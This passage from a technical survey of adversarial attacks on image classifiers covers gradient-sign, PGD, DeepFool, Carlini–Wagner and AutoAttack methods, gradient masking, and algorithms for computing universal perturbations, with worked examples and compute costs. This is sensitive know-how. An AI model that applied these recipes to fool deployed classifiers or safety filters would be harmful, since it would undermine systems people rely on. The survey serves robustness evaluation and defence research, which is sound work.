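If the loss were linear, an attack with a random step of α = ε/2 would raise the loss only about half as much as FGSM does, because the random step and the gradient step would cancel on about half of the pixel values and add up to the full ε on the rest. In practice, the random step raised the error rate on all five ImageNet networks tested, for example from 69.6% to 80.0% on the ordinary Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the loss is generally less smooth very close to an image than slightly further away.

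In the experiments of *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), a random start weakened a one-step attack, although it was useful during training.

### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method, also known as I-FGSM. It starts at the original image and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y))),

where Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Every step costs one gradient evaluation, and ten steps is a common choice. Tao and colleagues set α to ε divided by the number of steps, so a value moves by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With ε = 8 and ten steps of 0.8, a value that rises seven times and falls three times ends up only 3.2 above where it started.

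The extra precision has a drawback when images are photographed. Kurakin and colleagues also showed adversarial images to a classifier through a phone camera. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the FGSM images still fooled the classifier, but the iterative methods' images did not.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses almost the same update. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from a random point within the budget. Its steps can add up to more than ε because the projection brings the image back whenever it leaves the allowed range. The attack increases the loss, and is called descent because it descends on the negative loss. An attacker can also run PGD from several random starts and keep the best result.

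Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on networks that they had trained to resist it, where extra steps should matter most:

| Network and budget | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
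| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, one gradient removes about three quarters as much accuracy as 20 gradients do. On MNIST, 2,000 gradients lower accuracy by only 6.3 points more than one gradient does. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an MNIST network with the same design but ordinary training from 99.2% to 6.4%, leaving little accuracy for extra steps to remove.

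The returns diminish because the loss stops rising after a few steps. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, and none was exceptionally high. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

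### Gradient masking

A network can resist FGSM because its gradient points in an unhelpful direction, even though a damaging perturbation exists within the budget. This is gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from their attack with a random start and one step. It then classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 18.0%. (A later section covers catastrophic overfitting, the sudden form of this failure during training.)

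A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let s be the change to a single pixel value, with ε = 8. Suppose the loss rises by 0.01 per unit of s between −1 and 1, but falls by 0.02 per unit everywhere else. At s = 0 the gradient is positive, so FGSM moves to s = 8, where the loss is 0.13 lower than at s = 0. Moving to s = −8 would have raised it by 0.13. More steps alone do not solve the problem, because an iterative attack that starts at 0 and takes steps of 2 alternates between 2 and 0 indefinitely. From a random start below −1, however, the same attack goes straight to −8. Such starts make up 7/16 of the range, so a few random restarts will probably include one.

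Tramèr and colleagues found similar behaviour in an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples. The one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%, slightly above the 22.0% on clean images. Adding the random start raised it to 64.8%, more than the 58.3% from two gradient steps without a random start. Following the network's gradient at the original image was therefore a worse first step than moving in a random direction.

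The surface was not flat, since the average gradient was longer on the trained network (0.17) than on the ordinary one (0.10). But the gradient predicted the loss further away less well. The one-step attack achieved about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved on the ordinary network, and about 7% on the trained one. Although 19% is a small share, the attack only has to make another class score higher than the correct one, which usually takes far less than the maximum loss.

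### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, does not need a budget. It estimates how far the image is from the decision boundary and moves it there. Take a classifier with two classes whose label is the sign of a score f(x). Near the image, the score is approximately f(x) + ∇f(x)·r for a perturbation r. Setting this to zero gives a flat boundary, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it points straight at it:

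r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

Each DeepFool step has length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂, the current score divided by the fastest rate at which the score can change. For example, a score of 3 and a gradient of length 1.5 give a step of length 2. If the classifier is linear, this step is the smallest perturbation in the ℓ2 norm that reaches the boundary. Otherwise the boundary curves and the step may fall short, so DeepFool recomputes the score and the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2%, because the steps are computed only to reach the boundary and the image has to cross it.

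With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each competing class by dividing the gap between the current class's score and that class's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. Suppose an image has a score of 5 for "whale", 3 for "seal" and 1 for "turtle". The gaps are 2 and 4. If the gradient differences have lengths of 0.5 for "seal" and 2 for "turtle", the distances are 4 and 2. DeepFool therefore moves towards "turtle", even though "seal" has the higher score. If the real gap to "turtle" after this step is 0.3 instead of zero, and the new gradient difference has length 1.5, the next step has length 0.2. The total perturbation then has a length of at most 2.2 before the final 2% is added.

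Under the ℓ∞ norm, the step for two classes is a gradient-sign step of size |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₁. This is FGSM with a step size calculated from the score instead of fixed in advance.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations, but each iteration requires a gradient for every class it considers. Ten classes therefore require up to about 30 backward passes in total. Considering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 1,000 passes per iteration, so implementations such as the one in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) let the user limit the number of classes. The method also can't target a chosen wrong label. Because it needs little computation, it is useful as a component of the original algorithm for universal perturbations.

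In the 2015 timings, DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image on GoogLeNet, ten times as long as FGSM, but FGSM's perturbations were about 25 times as large in the ℓ2 norm. The size comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε per network, the smallest that fooled 90% of images, so easy images received much larger perturbations than they needed. Measuring size in the ℓ2 norm also favours DeepFool. On four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's in the ℓ2 norm but only 1.9 to 3 times as large in the ℓ∞ norm.

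DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, because it chooses each step greedily, without revisiting earlier ones. But on a CIFAR-10 network it found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS, and took 1.1 seconds per image instead of more than 50.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also look for the smallest change, but they spend more computation on it and can aim for a chosen class t. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

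‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ),

where the Zᵢ are logits, the raw scores before softmax. The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second is the lead of the strongest other class over t. With κ = 0 it falls to zero once t has the highest score, and a larger κ demands a clear margin.

Adam, an optimiser that bases each step on running averages of past gradients, then updates δ repeatedly. An example in *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, uses c = 1 and 100 steps, which take 100 gradient evaluations. As with L-BFGS, nobody knows the best c in advance, so trying ten values would take 1,000 evaluations.

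Using the difference between logits as the loss avoids a kind of gradient masking that extra steps can't overcome, in which rounding makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly zero. With two classes and single precision, this happens if the correct class leads by 110 in logits. Dividing all the logits by 10 would leave every predicted label unchanged but reduce the lead to 11, which is small enough to give a usable gradient. The logit difference has a usable gradient both before and after the division.

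Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first one. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of images.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many overestimates of robustness on PGD's fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and adds momentum, so three quarters of each move comes from the new gradient step and one quarter from the previous move. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

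AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the difference between two logits by the spread of the top logits, so that rescaling them has no effect. It takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, as DeepFool does. It also takes 100 steps for each of nine classes.
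- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

A full run on one image therefore takes 1,900 gradient-based steps and up to 5,000 further forward passes. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 defended networks. Accuracy under the attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One CIFAR-10 defence still had 89.48% accuracy after 100 steps of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but the full ensemble reduced it to 0.00%.

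This result limits where Mądry and colleagues' conjecture applies, but the conjecture still stands for the networks they studied. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of their MNIST network from 89.62% to 88.50%. PGD was nearly as strong as the best known attack on networks with informative gradients, but it could greatly overestimate the robustness of networks without them.

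The choice of loss often mattered more than how the attack chose its steps. Averaged over 43 networks, the best fixed-step PGD left an accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with Carlini and Wagner's difference of logits. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 54.00%. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack failed to improve on the earlier result for only one network. On that network, a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image, had left an accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack left 52.84%.

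### Counts and run times

| Attack | What it looks for | Usual cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, with or without a random start | Highest loss within the budget | 1 gradient |
| Basic iterative method | Highest loss within the budget | About 10 gradients |
| PGD | Highest loss within the budget | 7 to 100 gradients per start |
| DeepFool | Smallest change | Up to about 30 backward passes with ten classes |
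| Carlini–Wagner | Smallest change | About 100 gradients per value of c |
| AutoAttack | Any success within the budget | About 1,900 gradients and up to 5,000 forward passes |

Tao and colleagues recently timed ten-step attacks on ResNet-34, using one NVIDIA A30 graphics card and batches of 50 images. The basic iterative method took 20.7 seconds, PGD took 21.3, and NCS, an attack designed to work across networks, took 288.4. Their table does not give the number of images, but the times are much more likely to cover their whole test set of 1,000 than a single batch. If so, PGD took 21 milliseconds per image and the card computed about 470 gradients per second. If the times cover a single batch, the card computed only 23 per second, less than twice the rate of the modest card in the 2015 *DeepFool* timings.

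*Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) reports both the number of network passes and the run time for attacks on robust networks. The attacks used one start of 50 steps, with the average change per pixel value limited to 4/255 and individual changes capped at around 12/255. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy made 50 backward and 53 forward passes, and took an average of 2.86 seconds per run on CIFAR-10 and 3.29 seconds on ImageNet. The paper's software list includes two Tesla T4 graphics cards. The table doesn't specify whether a run covers one image or one batch, but it can't cover all 1,000 ImageNet images, because that would require two modest cards to compute about 15,000 gradients per second on large networks. If a run covers one image, which is the slowest case, 50 gradients took about three seconds.

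The same table includes PMA, an attack on the difference between class probabilities. It also made 50 backward passes, but it made 102 forward passes and took about 43% longer. If the extra forward passes account for all the extra time, each took about 45% as long as a complete gradient evaluation. Shirian and Vadaei also used a single gradient at the clean image to steer the perturbation towards sensitive regions. This raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 points over the best of the three comparison attacks on each network. In a test on three of the networks, the method worked equally well when that gradient replaced one of the 50 steps, so the gain did not come from extra computation.

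By these counts, single-image attacks are much closer to universal perturbations in computation than FGSM alone would suggest. If a universal perturbation takes 5,000 gradient evaluations to find, it needs 5,000 times as many as FGSM on one image, 500 times as many as a ten-step attack and 50 times as many as one 100-step Carlini–Wagner run. A full AutoAttack run takes the equivalent of about 4,150 gradient evaluations, counting each of its 5,000 forward passes as 45% of one. Testing a defence thoroughly requires that much computation, but someone who wants to fool an ordinary network on one image can stop at the first success, which usually takes ten gradient evaluations or fewer.

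## How is one perturbation computed for a whole dataset?

To find a universal perturbation, an attacker has to combine information from many images into one pattern, and a change that helps fool the classifier on one image can make the pattern fail on another. The first algorithm builds the pattern by adding up DeepFool perturbations, one image at a time. Most newer methods instead average gradients over a batch of images, which makes each step very similar to FGSM.

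### Visit, push, project

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a collection of images, a budget ε and a target fooling rate, such as 80%. The perturbation δ starts at zero, and the algorithm visits the images in turn:

1. Add δ to the next image and check the predicted label. If it differs from the label of the clean image, skip this image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r that changes the label of the image with δ already added. DeepFool gives an approximate answer.
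3. Add r to δ.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping every value to between −ε and ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, it means shrinking the whole pattern if it is longer than ε.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the collection. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise begin another round.

The algorithm runs DeepFool only on images where δ does not yet fool the classifier. The other images take little more than a forward pass, so the rounds need less computation as δ improves.

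The algorithm looks for a universal perturbation within the budget, not necessarily the smallest one, and which one it finds depends on the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran it five times on GoogLeNet with the images in different orders and got five patterns that look similar but point in very different directions. The cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

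### Three images in two dimensions

A small example shows why one round is often not enough. Suppose that images have only two pixel values, and that the perturbation changes them by a and b. Image A changes its label when a is at least 2, image B when b − a is at least 1, and image C when b is at least 3. With ε = 3 in the ℓ∞ norm, the algorithm takes four steps:

| Visit | Push | Perturbation (a, b) | Images fooled |
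|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, image A | (+2, 0) | (2, 0) | A |
| Round 1, image B | (−1.5, +1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | B |
| Round 1, image C | (0, +1.5) | (0.5, 3) | B and C |
| Round 2, image A | (+1.5, 0) | (2, 3) | A, B and C |

The shortest push for B lowers a from 2 to 0.5, so the perturbation no longer fools A. In the second round the algorithm raises a again, and B stays fooled because the push for C has already raised b.

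A smaller budget can make the algorithm fail altogether. With ε = 2, no perturbation can fool C, and none can fool both A and B, because fooling A takes a = 2 and fooling B would then take b = 3. The first round ends at (0.5, 2), which fools only B. Every later round raises a to 2 for A, lowers it to 1.5 for B and clips b at 2, so it ends at (1.5, 2), which fools none of the images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. An attacker can lessen this problem by keeping the best perturbation found so far.

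### The first fooling rates

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for each network from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, with ε = 10. They tested each perturbation on the 50,000 unseen validation images. The fooling rate was 77.8% for VGG-19, 78.3% for VGG-16, 78.9% for GoogLeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 93.3% for CaffeNet and 93.7% for VGG-F. The rates on the 10,000 training images were at most 1.9 percentage points higher, so the perturbations had hardly overfitted. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, one for every two classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

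Other researchers have got different figures from the same algorithm. For GoogLeNet with 10,000 images and the same ε, *Fast-UAP* (Dai and Shu, 2019) reports a fooling rate of 87.0%. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 55.0%, and only 15.9% with 500 images, barely more than random noise achieves. Differences between implementations, such as when they stop, may account for much of this spread, so a newer method's advantage over the original algorithm can depend heavily on whose results for the original are used.

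### FGSM on a batch average

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the separate pushes with one optimisation problem. They look for the perturbation that maximises the average loss over N images:

(1/N) · [J(x₁ + δ) + … + J(x_N + δ)], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Computing the gradient over all the images before every step would take a lot of computation. The method therefore takes a minibatch, a small random group of perhaps 128 images, and updates δ after each one:

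δ ← Clip(δ + α · sign(average of ∇ₓJ(xᵢ + δ) over the minibatch)).

Here Clip keeps every value between −ε and ε. Each gradient in the average is the same input gradient as in FGSM, taken at the image plus the current δ. The update is exactly FGSM if the minibatch contains one image, δ starts at zero, and α = ε. With more images, it is FGSM applied to the gradient averaged over the batch. Shafahi and colleagues used α = 1 and ε = 10 to attack ImageNet networks, so their attack resembles the basic iterative method with new images at every step.

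The method averages the gradients before taking signs, so images with large gradients have more influence. Suppose one pixel value has gradient entries of +0.003, −0.001 and −0.001 on three images. The average is positive, so the step raises the value, although lowering it would increase the loss on two of the three. An image that the network classifies with near certainty has a very small gradient, so it has almost no influence on the average until δ has started to raise its loss, although FGSM could attack that image individually.

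Another weakness of the average loss is that one image can dominate it, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation gives one of ten images a loss of 50 and the other nine a loss of 0.1, while a second gives all ten a loss of 3, which means a probability of only 5% for the correct class. The average losses are 5.09 and 3, so maximising the average favours the first perturbation, which fools only one image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a value β. With β = 9, the averages become 0.99 and 3, which favours the second perturbation, the one likely to fool all ten images. An image whose loss is above the cap also contributes a gradient of zero, much as the original algorithm skips images it has already fooled. In tests on Inception-V3, the attack worked better with β = 9 than without a cap.

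Using the sign of the gradient instead of its raw value also makes a large difference. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% accuracy on clean images, plain gradient steps with ε = 8 reduced accuracy to 42.6%, while sign steps reduced it to 13.8%. Adam and gradient steps with momentum did about as well as sign steps.

On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues ran both algorithms on the same 5,000 images for ten rounds, with ε = 10. They measured accuracy on the validation images instead of the fooling rate:

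| Network | Clean images | Original algorithm | Stochastic gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% |

The stochastic-gradient method was also about 13 times faster on average. It reduced accuracy on two other networks as well, from 76.8% to 16.4% on ResNet-152 and from 78% to 20.1% on Inception-V3. The comparison stopped both methods after ten rounds, so it doesn't show how much the original algorithm would have gained from running longer.

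Recent papers still use both loops outside ordinary image classification. *CIVA* (2026), on attacking agents that act on what they see, uses minibatch-average sign steps as its universal baseline and adds the resulting pattern to every frame. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, keeps the original routine of visiting, skipping, pushing and projecting, but replaces DeepFool with a fixed-length gradient step and changes only the features a mask allows.

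### How many images does it take?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared several methods with 10,000 and with 500 training images, at ε = 10. Averaged over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, the fooling rates on the network used to compute each perturbation were:

| Method | 10,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 69.4% | 27.1% |
| GAP, a trained generator | 81.9% | 56.5% |
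| Stochastic gradient | 91.7% | 60.4% |
| SGA | 94.5% | 77.9% |
| AT-UAP | 94.7% | 86.6% |
| DM-UAP | 95.9% | 92.3% |

SGA, AT-UAP and DM-UAP all build on the stochastic-gradient method. SGA combines the gradients of several small batches to estimate the gradient for a large one. AT-UAP makes the problem harder by slightly changing the training images before each update so that the network classifies them more confidently, and then looks for a δ that still fools the network. DM-UAP, the method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, does the same and also adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss. Both adjustments start small and grow over 20 rounds. The final perturbation has to work against many slightly different networks and images, which makes it less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them.

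This extra work gains only about four points over the plain stochastic-gradient method with 10,000 images, but almost 32 points with 500. However, DM-UAP takes about five times as long on VGG-16.

Some of the plain method's drop at 500 images may simply be due to fewer updates, if Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept the same schedule for 500 images as for 10,000. With 20 rounds and minibatches of 125 images, the method makes 1,600 updates on 10,000 images but only 80 on 500. Shafahi and colleagues avoided much of this difference by using 100 rounds for 500 images, 40 for 1,000 or 2,000, and ten for larger collections. They still found that the attack improved markedly once it had more images than the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

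However, an attacker may need far fewer images than that. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, got a fooling rate of 96.0% on VGG-16 from 64 images and 93.5% from 32, compared with 97.4% from the full training set. On ResNet-50, 64 and 32 images both gave 91.8%. Their method, Cosine-UAP, differs from the stochastic-gradient method in two ways:

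- **The loss.** It minimises the cosine similarity between the network's logits (its raw class scores) on the clean image and on the perturbed one. This needs no labels, and because cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, no single image can dominate the average.
- **The images.** It rotates, crops and flips them at random, so the optimiser rarely sees exactly the same picture twice.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues blame overfitting for the poor results of earlier methods on small collections. The images don't have to be varied, since the fooling rate was only marginally lower when they used images from a single class than when they used all the classes.

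Overfitting to a small sample also appears in attacks on current multimodal models, which answer questions about images. In a test reported in *Semantic Router* (2025), a universal perturbation computed from ten images almost always worked on those ten, but its success rate against the model LLaVA on 20 new images was 10% in one setting. Computing the perturbation from 50 images raised this to 95%. The test set was small, but the number of successes rose from two to 19.

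### Choosing aligned pushes

The shortest push for each image is not necessarily the best one for the whole collection. Dai and Shu start from the formula for the length of a sum of two vectors:

‖δ + r‖₂² = ‖δ‖₂² + ‖r‖₂² + 2‖δ‖₂‖r‖₂ cos(angle between δ and r).

If δ has length 3 and r has length 1, their sum has length 4 when they point the same way, about 3.2 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The original algorithm does not account for the angle between them, so successive pushes can partly cancel. Fast-UAP instead chooses a push that makes the classifier mislabel the current image and points as closely as possible in the direction of δ.

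In the example with three images, the perturbation after the first visit was (2, 0). The shortest push that fooled the classifier on B was (−1.5, +1.5), but adding it meant the classifier was no longer fooled on A. A push of (0, +3) also works for B and is better aligned with (2, 0). It is about 40% longer, but adding it gives (2, 3) directly, which fools the classifier on all three images.

With 10,000 images and ε = 10, Fast-UAP had higher fooling rates than the original algorithm on all seven networks that Dai and Shu tested, by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The rate rose from 81.5% to 90.7% on DenseNet-121 and from 77.9% to 80.9% on ResNeXt-101. Fast-UAP also needed only about 2,500 images to reach a 60% fooling rate on ResNet-50, while the original algorithm needed about 6,500.

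δ reaches the edge of the budget sooner because it grows faster. Both algorithms have the same budget, so faster growth does not explain why the final fooling rate is higher. Dai and Shu leave that question to future work.

### One direction from 64 perturbations

If single-image perturbations for different images tend to point in similar directions, an attacker could compute a few of them and extract what they have in common. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*, do this with 64 images. They compute a perturbation for each image, using the plain gradient, FGSM or DeepFool, and scale it to length 1. The scaled perturbations u₁, …, u₆₄ become the rows of a matrix. The universal perturbation is a multiple of the matrix's top right singular vector, which is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

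(u₁ · v)² + … + (u₆₄ · v)².

With the gradient or FGSM, the method needs only 64 gradient evaluations and a standard matrix calculation, which makes it one of the least computationally intensive ways to find a universal perturbation.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let λ be the average of (u · v)² over the whole distribution of images, and let c be a chosen level of alignment between 0 and 1. If the single-image attack has a fooling rate of F, the universal perturbation has a fooling rate of at least

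F − (1 − λ)/(1 − c²),

as long as it is 1/c times as long as the longest single-image perturbation. With λ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the universal perturbation is twice as long and loses at most 13 points. With λ = 0.5, the possible loss is already 67 points, so the guarantee is useful only if nearly all the perturbations lie close to one line. The proof assumes that any change with a large enough component along an image's own perturbation will fool the network on that image. It also lets the sign of v depend on the image. An attacker who adds the same +v to every image may therefore fool fewer of them than the formula promises.

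The gradient version's measured fooling rates are low. Perturbations with 4% of the average image's Euclidean length changed 12% of labels on VGG-16, 13% on VGG-19 and 10% on ResNet-50. Random noise with values between −10 and 10 is about as long and changes roughly as many labels. When the perturbation's length was raised to 14.2%, the rates rose to 34%, 38% and 28%. Kamath and colleagues call their results comparable to the original algorithm's, which is true when the original also has only 64 images. The original algorithm's fooling rates were 82% to 90% with 10,000 images and the 4% limit.

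Singular vectors work better when they are computed for a hidden layer. An earlier method by Khrulkov and Oseledets computes the perturbation that most changes the output of one hidden layer, averaged over 64 images. With ε = 10, its fooling rates were 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. It requires more computation and a search for the best layer to attack. Singular-vector methods need less computation than Cosine-UAP, but all these rates are far below the 92% to 96% that Cosine-UAP gets from the same number of images.

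Researchers have used the same shortcut outside image classification, on neural networks that decode noisy transmissions. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) compares an attack that averages gradients with one that computes its direction in closed form from the gradients' principal component. It describes the averaging attack as powerful but computationally demanding.

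### Attacks without any images

An attacker who has the network but no suitable images can use artificial inputs. An early approach makes the perturbation excite the network's layers as strongly as possible, on the theory that this overwhelms the features of any real image. In the comparison by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, the best-known method of this kind, GD-UAP, had an average fooling rate of 51.6% on the five networks in the table above, or 64.4% when it also used the typical range of pixel values. Cosine-UAP with the full ImageNet training set averaged 94.2%.

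Better artificial images close much of this gap. Zhang, Benz and colleagues ran Cosine-UAP on jigsaw images, random patterns that combine smooth areas with detail at several scales, as photographs do. The average fooling rate was 84%, compared with 68% for Gaussian noise and 62% for images of a single flat colour. On GoogLeNet, the rate with jigsaw images was only three points lower than with real photographs, but on ResNet-152 it was 25 points lower.

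In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) take the training images from the perturbation itself. They noticed that a network assigns different labels to different parts of a universal perturbation, as it would to parts of a photograph. Their method, PSP-UAP, adds random noise to the current perturbation, cuts out random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles these images and updates the perturbation to increase the activations in the network's layers, giving more weight to images on which the perturbation has had little effect so far.

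PSP-UAP had an average fooling rate of 90.0% on the five networks, ranging from 81.4% on GoogLeNet to 96.3% on VGG-16. SGA, which uses real images, averaged 95.9% in the same comparison, so doing without them lowered the average by about six points. PSP-UAP doesn't save computation, since it makes up to 10,000 updates with ten images each, or 100,000 gradient evaluations. Lee and colleagues also chose some of its settings by testing on 1,000 ImageNet training images, so the method isn't entirely free of data.

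For some uses, a lower fooling rate is acceptable if the method needs no data. *LymphNode* (2026), a method for locking a neural network against unauthorised use, uses GD-UAP instead of SGA or DM-UAP. It has to disable only one known model, so it gains little from methods that need large collections of images to work on unknown models.

### Trained generators

Other methods train a second neural network, a generator, to output the perturbation. The attacker updates the generator's parameters instead of the pixel values of δ. This improves on the original algorithm because training can use whole batches of images, and a generator that starts from random noise can produce a new perturbation for each noise sample.

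The fooling rates are good but no longer the best. GAP, one of the first such methods, reported 82.7% on GoogLeNet, 83.7% on VGG-16 and 80.1% on VGG-19. NAG, another generator, averaged 87.1% on the five networks, with 96.4% on AlexNet but only 77.6% on VGG-16. Cosine-UAP, which optimises δ directly, reached 94.2% without training a second network. GAP also needs plenty of data, as shown by its fall from 81.9% to 56.5% in the comparison above.

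### Newer architectures and tasks

Most of these fooling rates were measured on convolutional networks that were already several years old when the newer methods appeared. Such networks apply small filters across an image. Lee and colleagues also tested PSP-UAP on two more recent designs. On ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, its fooling rate was 86.6%, more than twice that of the previous data-free method. On DeiT3, a vision transformer, it was 9.5%, no better than random noise typically does on other networks. The researchers suggest the method fails there because its design assumes a convolutional network. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which studies models that reconstruct scenes in three dimensions, also cites recent work on the limits of such attacks against transformers.

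Methods designed for transformers do work on them. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) targets large, general-purpose transformers that analyse images of tissue. The attack uses 900 images and a cosine loss that compares the model's internal feature vectors instead of its class scores. The perturbation often shows a visible grid, which matches the way a transformer divides an image into patches. A comparison with random noise of the same strength confirmed that the attack's effect depends on this structure.

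An attacker can also find a universal perturbation without gradients. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations, combines the most successful ones and makes random changes. After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, the resulting perturbation reduced that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%. If the algorithm tests every candidate on a full batch of 64 images, the search takes about 205,000 forward passes. The stochastic-gradient method reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 19.8% with 50,000 gradient evaluations, but its perturbation could be larger, because a budget of ε = 10 allows an average squared change per pixel value of up to 100, while the genetic algorithm's was below 50.

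A single perturbation may not be the best choice for multimodal models that take several images at once. In *LAMP* (2026), with ε = 12, the attack succeeded considerably more often with two universal perturbations, each applied to a different input image, than with one. Using more than two made little further difference.

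## Why can one perturbation fool most images, and why must it be larger?

A universal perturbation can only work if many images are vulnerable to the same pattern. Perturbations computed separately for each image don't need this overlap, so they have an advantage under the same size limit. A universal attack usually compensates with larger pixel changes. How much larger depends on how similar the vulnerable directions are across images.

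### One choice for all images

Write Jᵢ(δ) for the loss on image i after adding δ. Let δ* be the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest average loss over N images. Separate perturbations do at least as well, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For every image, Jᵢ(δ*) ≤ max_δ Jᵢ(δ), because δ* is itself within the budget.
2. Averaging over the images gives max_δ [(1/N) Σ Jᵢ(δ)] = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ(δ*) ≤ (1/N) Σ [max_δ Jᵢ(δ)].

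The two sides are equal only if one perturbation is the best choice for every image. This is always true with a single image, and the universal problem then becomes the single-image problem. Likewise, the hidden-layer method in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) gives exactly the FGSM perturbation if it uses one image and replaces the hidden layer with the loss.

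In practice, a universal perturbation can still cause more errors with a smaller ε than a one-step attack computed for each image. On Inception v3, Tramèr and colleagues' one-step attack gave an error rate of 69.6% with ε = 16, while the universal perturbation that Shafahi and colleagues computed for the same architecture gave about 80% with ε = 10.

### Two classes and a thousand

In a linear model with two classes, a fixed perturbation can't fool images of both classes, because it moves every image's score by the same amount. The worst perturbation, which *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) writes as −yε · sign(w), depends on the label y, so the attacker has to flip its sign for images of the other class.

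The earlier example with 1,000 inputs shows what happens without the reversal. The best perturbation there moved the score by 5. Take one image of the positive class with a score of +2 and one of the negative class with a score of −2:

| Perturbation | Score of positive image | Score of negative image | Average loss | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | 0.13 | 0 of 2 |
| The same push for both | −3 | −7 | 1.52 | 1 of 2 |
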